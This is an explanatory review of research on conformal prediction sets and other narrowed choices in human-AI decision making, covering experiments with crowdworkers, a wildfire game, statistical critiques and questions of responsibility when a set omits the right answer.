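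De Toni and colleagues tested the greedy method on a simulated expert who followed exactly the choice model that the algorithm used, an advantage it would not have with real people. They also helped conformal prediction by reporting its results for the α that did best on the test images. At noise level 110, the simulated expert's accuracy with conformal sets was 0.919, while real people's best accuracy in the human study stayed below 0.90. The two experiments used different splits of the images, but the choice model's error seems to be several times larger than the greedy method's gain at this noise level. Without a trial of greedy sets on real people, there is little reason to expect that particular gain in practice.

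### Narrowing actions in a wildfire game

Many decisions come in sequences, and each one affects the options that follow. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested the strict design in a game about containing a forest fire. The study came out in October 2025, and the final version appeared at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics in May 2026.

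The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and the remaining fires may spread to healthy neighbours, more easily where there are more trees. A burning tile burns out after three turns if the player does not put it out. When no fires remain, the score is the number of healthy tiles.

An AI agent, trained on 150,000 simulated games, rates every burning tile according to how much forest the player could save by putting it out first. The system rescales the ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and the player can choose any tile whose rating is within a parameter ε of the best. If four burning tiles have ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.80 and 0, the player can choose only the best tile when ε = 0, two tiles when ε = 0.1, three when ε = 0.25, and all four when ε = 1.

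The system also adds a small random boost to the ratings of all tiles except the best. This makes the average result change gradually with ε, so testing one value also gives information about nearby values. The researchers' search method tests the middle of each interval of ε values, discards intervals with clearly worse results and divides the others in half. In replays of the study data, it found good values with fewer games than an evenly spaced search. The researchers also proved a guarantee for the method, but with their experiment's settings the formula for the probability of failure gives more than 1, so the replays are the only evidence here that the method works.

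Unlike conformal prediction, this procedure does not guarantee how often the set will contain the best action. The designer has to use people's results to find an ε that works well.

### How much the players added

The researchers recruited 1,600 people through Prolific. Each played ten games, which gave 16,000 games in total and 400 for each value of ε. At the best ε, supported players earned an average reward 29.65% higher than unaided players did and 2.31% higher than the AI did playing alone.

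A player loses one point for each tile that catches fire, so the reward is negative, roughly the score minus 100. A reward "29.65% higher" therefore most naturally means that about 30% fewer tiles caught fire. If unaided players lost 50 tiles per game, for example, supported players would lose about 35.2 and the AI alone about 36.0. The AI alone would then achieve about 94% of the improvement over unaided players, and the players' own choices would save less than one more tile per game.

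That last part of the gain is uncertain, because the researchers chose the best ε from the same games they used to measure its benefit, and they describe no test on new games. This favours the combined system. At ε = 0 the player has almost no choice, so the result is close to the AI's own, and the highest of the 40 averages would probably be above the AI's even if people added nothing. If losses had a standard deviation of 20 tiles between games, the standard error of an average over 400 games would be one tile, which is more than the difference in the example.

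Other results make pure luck less likely. Straitouri and colleagues report that aided players did better than both the AI and unaided players at several values of ε. When they pooled the games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, the difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Before the main study, they had used simulated players, based on a pilot with 30 volunteers, to predict that the best values would lie between 0 and 0.3. However, they do not say that they chose the narrower range in advance, and the p-value does not account for choosing it after seeing the results. The improvement over unaided players is far too large for this problem to explain, but the small improvement over the AI needs a new test at a fixed ε.

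It is also unclear how long such an improvement would last. The researchers motivate their design with situations in which people know something the AI does not, such as what a patient has told a doctor, but in the game both see the same grid. Players can therefore help only where the agent's ratings are wrong, and a better-trained agent might leave them nothing to add. The researchers also didn't test a lenient version in which players could choose a faded tile, so the results can't show whether forcing players to choose from the set worked better than advising them to.

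The group has since returned to the question of how people learn when to trust an AI, which its strict systems avoid. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study yes-or-no decisions in which a person sees the AI's confidence and remains free to decide. They show that this learning is easier if the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's, meaning that a positive outcome never becomes less likely as the person's or the AI's confidence in it rises. The person then needs to learn only one threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of their own, instead of a separate rule for every combination of the two. Gomez-Rodriguez announced in September 2026 that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted the paper.

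## Other groups' experiments and the dispute over whether sets help, 2022–2026

Most researchers outside the Max Planck group who have tested prediction sets on people have used lenient systems, which allow answers from outside the set. Their results seem to conflict. Some found that sets help, while others found no effect or even worse performance. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies compare sets with unaided people, and others with a single predicted label, a list of fixed length or the AI working alone.

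### Sets against a single prediction

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) ran an early test, reported in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*. They asked 30 online workers to label 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, a public collection with 100 categories. Half of the workers saw a classifier's top choice for each photograph, and the other half saw a conformal set with a target coverage of 90%.

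The workers with sets rated the advice as more useful (6.9 out of 10 against 5.4) and trusted the model more (8.0 against 5.9), but both groups were right 76% of the time. This comparison therefore gives no evidence that sets raise accuracy. The researchers nevertheless write in their abstract that sets improve team performance over a single prediction, and Noorani and colleagues later cited the study as showing that sets can raise accuracy.

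With fifteen people per group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction. However, the choice of photographs should have favoured the sets. The classifier's top choice was wrong on six of the 18 photographs, and the researchers picked those six so that the set still contained the right label. Sets with 90% coverage would normally miss the right label on about two photographs in 18, but these apparently missed none.

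In a second experiment, with 60 people, Babbar and colleagues tested a system that has people label some photographs without a suggestion, which lets it show shorter sets for the rest. People were right 76% of the time with this system and 67% with ordinary sets. The researchers had again chosen the photographs, including twelve for which the new system gave a shorter set and three for which the ordinary set left out the right label.

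Those three photographs are a tiny sample, but 93% of the answers from people with ordinary sets were wrong labels taken from the set, even though these people were apparently free to choose a label outside it. The reported averages imply that people who saw no suggestion answered correctly about 28% of the time on the same photographs. A lenient system can therefore do much the same harm as a strict one if people defer to a misleading set.

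### Easy, hard and unfamiliar images

A much larger experiment found that the value of a set depends on the image. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 online workers each label 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels they could search freely. (This Zhang team is not the one behind the 2020 income study.) One group of 150 had no help, and the others saw the classifier's top choice, its top ten choices or a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%. Only the top choice and the top ten came with confidence scores.

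Twelve of the 16 photographs were unfamiliar to the classifier because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost. They counted a photograph as hard if the classifier gave the right label a low score. The table shows estimated accuracy in per cent. Dashes mark values that appear only in a chart in the paper.

| Photographs | Average set size | No help | Top choice | Top ten | Conformal set |
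|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | – | 55.6 | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | – | 89.6 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 23.6 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 45.1 |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer sets | 91 | 52.2 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 51.1 |

On easy photographs of either kind, sets did no better than the simpler displays and sometimes did worse. On hard ordinary photographs, only short sets helped. Accuracy with sets fell to 52.8% on the photographs whose sets averaged about 52 labels.

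Sets had the clearest advantage over the other displays on hard, unfamiliar photographs, where they also contained the right label far more often. Among the photographs in the study, 90% of these sets included the right label, compared with 60% of the top-ten lists in the third row of the table and 20% in the fourth. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of including the right answer than for the value of conformal prediction itself. In the fourth row, people without help did as well as those with sets and better than those with the other displays.

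Over all the photographs, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top choice, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. The classifier's top choice was right on about 57% of such a mix, so people with any of the three kinds of advice were more accurate than either people or the classifier alone. The researchers had chosen photographs on which the classifier was either nearly always right or usually wrong, which probably made it easier for people to improve on the classifier than it would be with a random sample.

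### Sets against lists of equal coverage

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of coverage from the effect of varying the number of labels by comparing conformal sets with fixed lists of three labels that had the same target coverage. Their preregistered trial had 450 online workers in nine groups of 50.

The three tasks were to name an object shown for 0.22 seconds, pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, and say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, one group of workers had no help, one saw the fixed list and one saw the conformal set. Workers who saw a list or set could choose labels outside it, and they knew how often it contained the right answer.

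On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008) or with no help. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists, even though the conformal sets contained the right label slightly less often. The gain must therefore come from the sets' varying length. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, depending on the task, and helped most when they contained only one label. When the researchers lengthened the emotion sets from 2.5 to 2.8 labels on average, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

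A set with one label is also a single prediction, though. The trial had no group that always saw a single prediction, so it can't show whether sets are better than that simplest kind of advice.

The AI alone was more accurate than people with sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, its accuracy was 67.2%, about eight percentage points higher than theirs. One possible reason is that the researchers hid the classifier's ranking, so a person shown three emotions could not tell which one it ranked highest. People with sets were more accurate than the AI on the object task, but so were people without help.

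A strict system, which requires people to answer from the set, would not have produced complementarity on the emotion task with these sets. People already chose 92% of their answers from the set. Even if the requirement had made all the remaining answers correct, accuracy would have risen by only about eight points, to roughly the level of the AI alone.

### Newer trials and the missing specialists

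*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* reports the most recent human trial, which is smaller and concerns a repeated exchange between a person and an AI. Fifty online workers estimated how many shapes of a certain kind were in a picture they saw for one second. Each gave a range of three numbers, then saw the AI's set and could revise the range.

Under one version of the system, people whose range had contained the right number dropped it in 35.3% of cases when the AI's set left it out, and in 5.1% when the set included it. Under another version, people who had missed the right number found it in 35.8% of cases when the AI's set included it, and in 6.4% when it did not. Pictures that misled the AI may also have been harder for people, so the AI's sets may not have caused the whole difference. No group worked without the AI, so it is unclear whether the system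 helped overall.

In no known trial do clinicians or other specialists make decisions with conformal prediction sets. The closest medical work examines only the sets. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares conformal sets for cervical cells with the sets of labels that several experts assigned. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too, which could waste a specialist's time or mislead them.

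A trial of prediction sets with specialists would be feasible. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) draws on data from 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays from 324 patient cases with and without AI predictions, though they were not shown prediction sets.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments contradict one another less when each comparison has its own column:

| Study | Could people leave the set? | Sets against people alone | Against one prediction | Against a fixed list | Against the AI alone |
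|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbar and colleagues | Apparently | Not tested | Equal | Not tested | Better on chosen photographs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Better overall | Depends on difficulty and set size | Depends on difficulty and set size | Better on chosen photographs |
| Cresswell and colleagues | Yes | Better on all three tasks | Not tested | Better on all three tasks | Better on one task of three |
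| Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez | Strict and lenient versions | Better | Not tested | Not tested | Probably slightly better when strict |

Prediction sets usually help people who would otherwise have no advice. Evidence is mixed on whether they help more than a single prediction, and only the trial by Cresswell and colleagues compares them with fixed-size lists of equal coverage.

None of the outside studies included a strict system, so the finding that strict sets work better than lenient ones still depends on the Max Planck group's experiment. The outside data suggest that the choice between strict and lenient matters little in some tasks. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, 92% to 99% of people's answers came from the conformal sets. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of people with sets always answered from them on ordinary photographs, but only 48% did on unfamiliar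 ones. A strict rule would have changed many more answers on the unfamiliar photographs, for better or worse.

### What coverage leaves out

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on conformal prediction has put coverage guarantees ahead of what people need to make decisions. Jessica Hullman also worked on the 2024 image-labelling study.

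Part of their criticism is that coverage is an average, while a doctor wants to know about one patient. Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual case, yet some applied papers describe conformal sets as personalised. Coverage is also averaged over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. In the nine-image example from the first section, coverage averages 80%, but its standard deviation across calibration sets is about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 images, it would be about 1.3 points. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) also warns that the usual guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

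A set also leaves open how a person should use it. Suppose half of a clinic's patients with a skin complaint have eczema, a third have psoriasis and a sixth have melanoma, and one patient's set, with 95% coverage, is {psoriasis, melanoma}. A doctor who rescales the clinic's rates to fit the set gives psoriasis a probability of 2/3 × 0.95, or about 63%, and melanoma about 32%. A doctor who treats both labels as equally likely gives each 50%, and one who guards against the worst outcome acts as if the patient had melanoma. Hullman and colleagues describe all three strategies and point out that the set alone cannot determine which is best.

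They also show that a set adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already knows how the visible features relate to the true label, so sets can help only people whose knowledge or attention is limited. Because coverage reflects only the model's inputs, it may be a poor guide for a doctor who has learned something else by talking to the patient.

Hullman and colleagues add that the measured benefits are small. They cite an advantage of only 4 percentage points over top-ten lists on unfamiliar photographs, which seems to be an average across the easy and hard photographs in the 2024 image-labelling study. On hard unfamiliar photographs, sets did better than top-ten lists by 9 points in one group and 21 in the other, but on easy ones they did worse by about 6.

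### How far tuning for accuracy answers the criticism

The Max Planck systems avoid part of this criticism because the group chooses α for people's accuracy rather than for coverage. Hullman and colleagues cite this as an example of putting human decisions first. People using a strict system also don't need to interpret coverage, since they only have to pick a label. If the people who take part in tuning have private information, their success rates will reflect it, at least on average.

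Tuning α for accuracy ignores how serious each mistake is, counting a missed melanoma the same as a missed case of eczema. It also doesn't guarantee that an α chosen for one group will suit another. Hullman and colleagues warn that settings found without studying why people do better "may be brittle to slight changes in the decision problem or expert population". The Max Planck group's human study tuned α for crowdworkers looking at everyday objects, so it provides little evidence about the right value for radiologists.

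Unequal costs can even make it a mistake to consider only the labels in the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out the best action for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the expected loss in the worst case. For an action a, that loss is

L(a) = in(a) + α · max(0, out(a) − in(a)),

where in(a) is the largest loss from the action if the truth is in the set, and out(a) is the largest loss if it isn't.

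Suppose the set is {eczema, psoriasis} and α is 0.05. Prescribing a cream leads to a loss of at most 10 if the patient has either disease but 1,000 if the patient has melanoma, so L is 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 59.5. Referring the patient to a specialist leads to a loss of 20 whatever the disease. The referral is the better choice, although a doctor who considered only the diseases in the set would prefer the cream. A strict system that allowed only treatments for those two diseases would rule out the referral. The formula assumes 95% coverage for this particular patient, which conformal prediction does not guarantee, but the argument for looking outside the set does not depend on the exact figure.

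### Complementarity as an exception

The group's claim of complementarity conflicts with the average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and in its 2026 update. That is a reason to replicate the group's results, because the measured gains over the AI alone are small in both the human study and the wildfire game. But an average does not refute a result from one design, especially one that restricts when people can overrule the AI.

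Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, offer one explanation for why gains are hard to achieve. They consider a person who doesn't know how good the AI is and wants a rule for using its advice that is sure to improve on their own judgement. Such a rule exists if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's. If they tend to run in the same direction, the rule exists only if the AI is informative enough and the person unreliable enough to make up for it. Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction on forecasting and social science benchmarks.

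The problem largely disappears for someone who knows how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, because they can then benefit from any new information in those predictions. A designer who tunes a strict system on labelled cases gains some of this knowledge on the expert's behalf. That may be one reason a strict system can succeed where optional advice fails, but the knowledge goes out of date if the cases or the experts change.

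### Judgement and responsibility

Even an accurate strict system takes decisions away from the person who may be held responsible for them. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* assumes that people are accountable for decisions made with AI and should choose how far to rely on it. Zhang and colleagues let participants search beyond the set because even a wrong suggestion may help them find the right answer.

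It is unclear who is responsible when the set omits the correct diagnosis. A doctor who recognises the disease but cannot enter it has made no error of judgement, yet the record shows a wrong diagnosis under the doctor's name. The designer accepted in advance that some sets would omit the correct answer, and the hospital chose to use the system. Hullman and colleagues note that organisations may keep a person in charge for liability reasons. A strict system could leave that person liable for decisions they have little control over.

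The Max Planck researchers reply that pilots accept similar limits and that an expert could switch the system off in extreme circumstances. The comparison shows that professionals can work within hard limits. But an aircraft's limits mostly reflect what it can safely do, while a prediction set depends on a classifier's scores and sometimes excludes the right answer by design.

An off switch would protect patients when a doctor is sure the set is wrong, and it would give the doctor a clearer share of responsibility for leaving the system on. But the doctor would again have to judge when to distrust the AI, a task the strict design removes. If doctors used the switch often, the system would in practice become lenient. In the group's human study, people with that freedom were less accurate.
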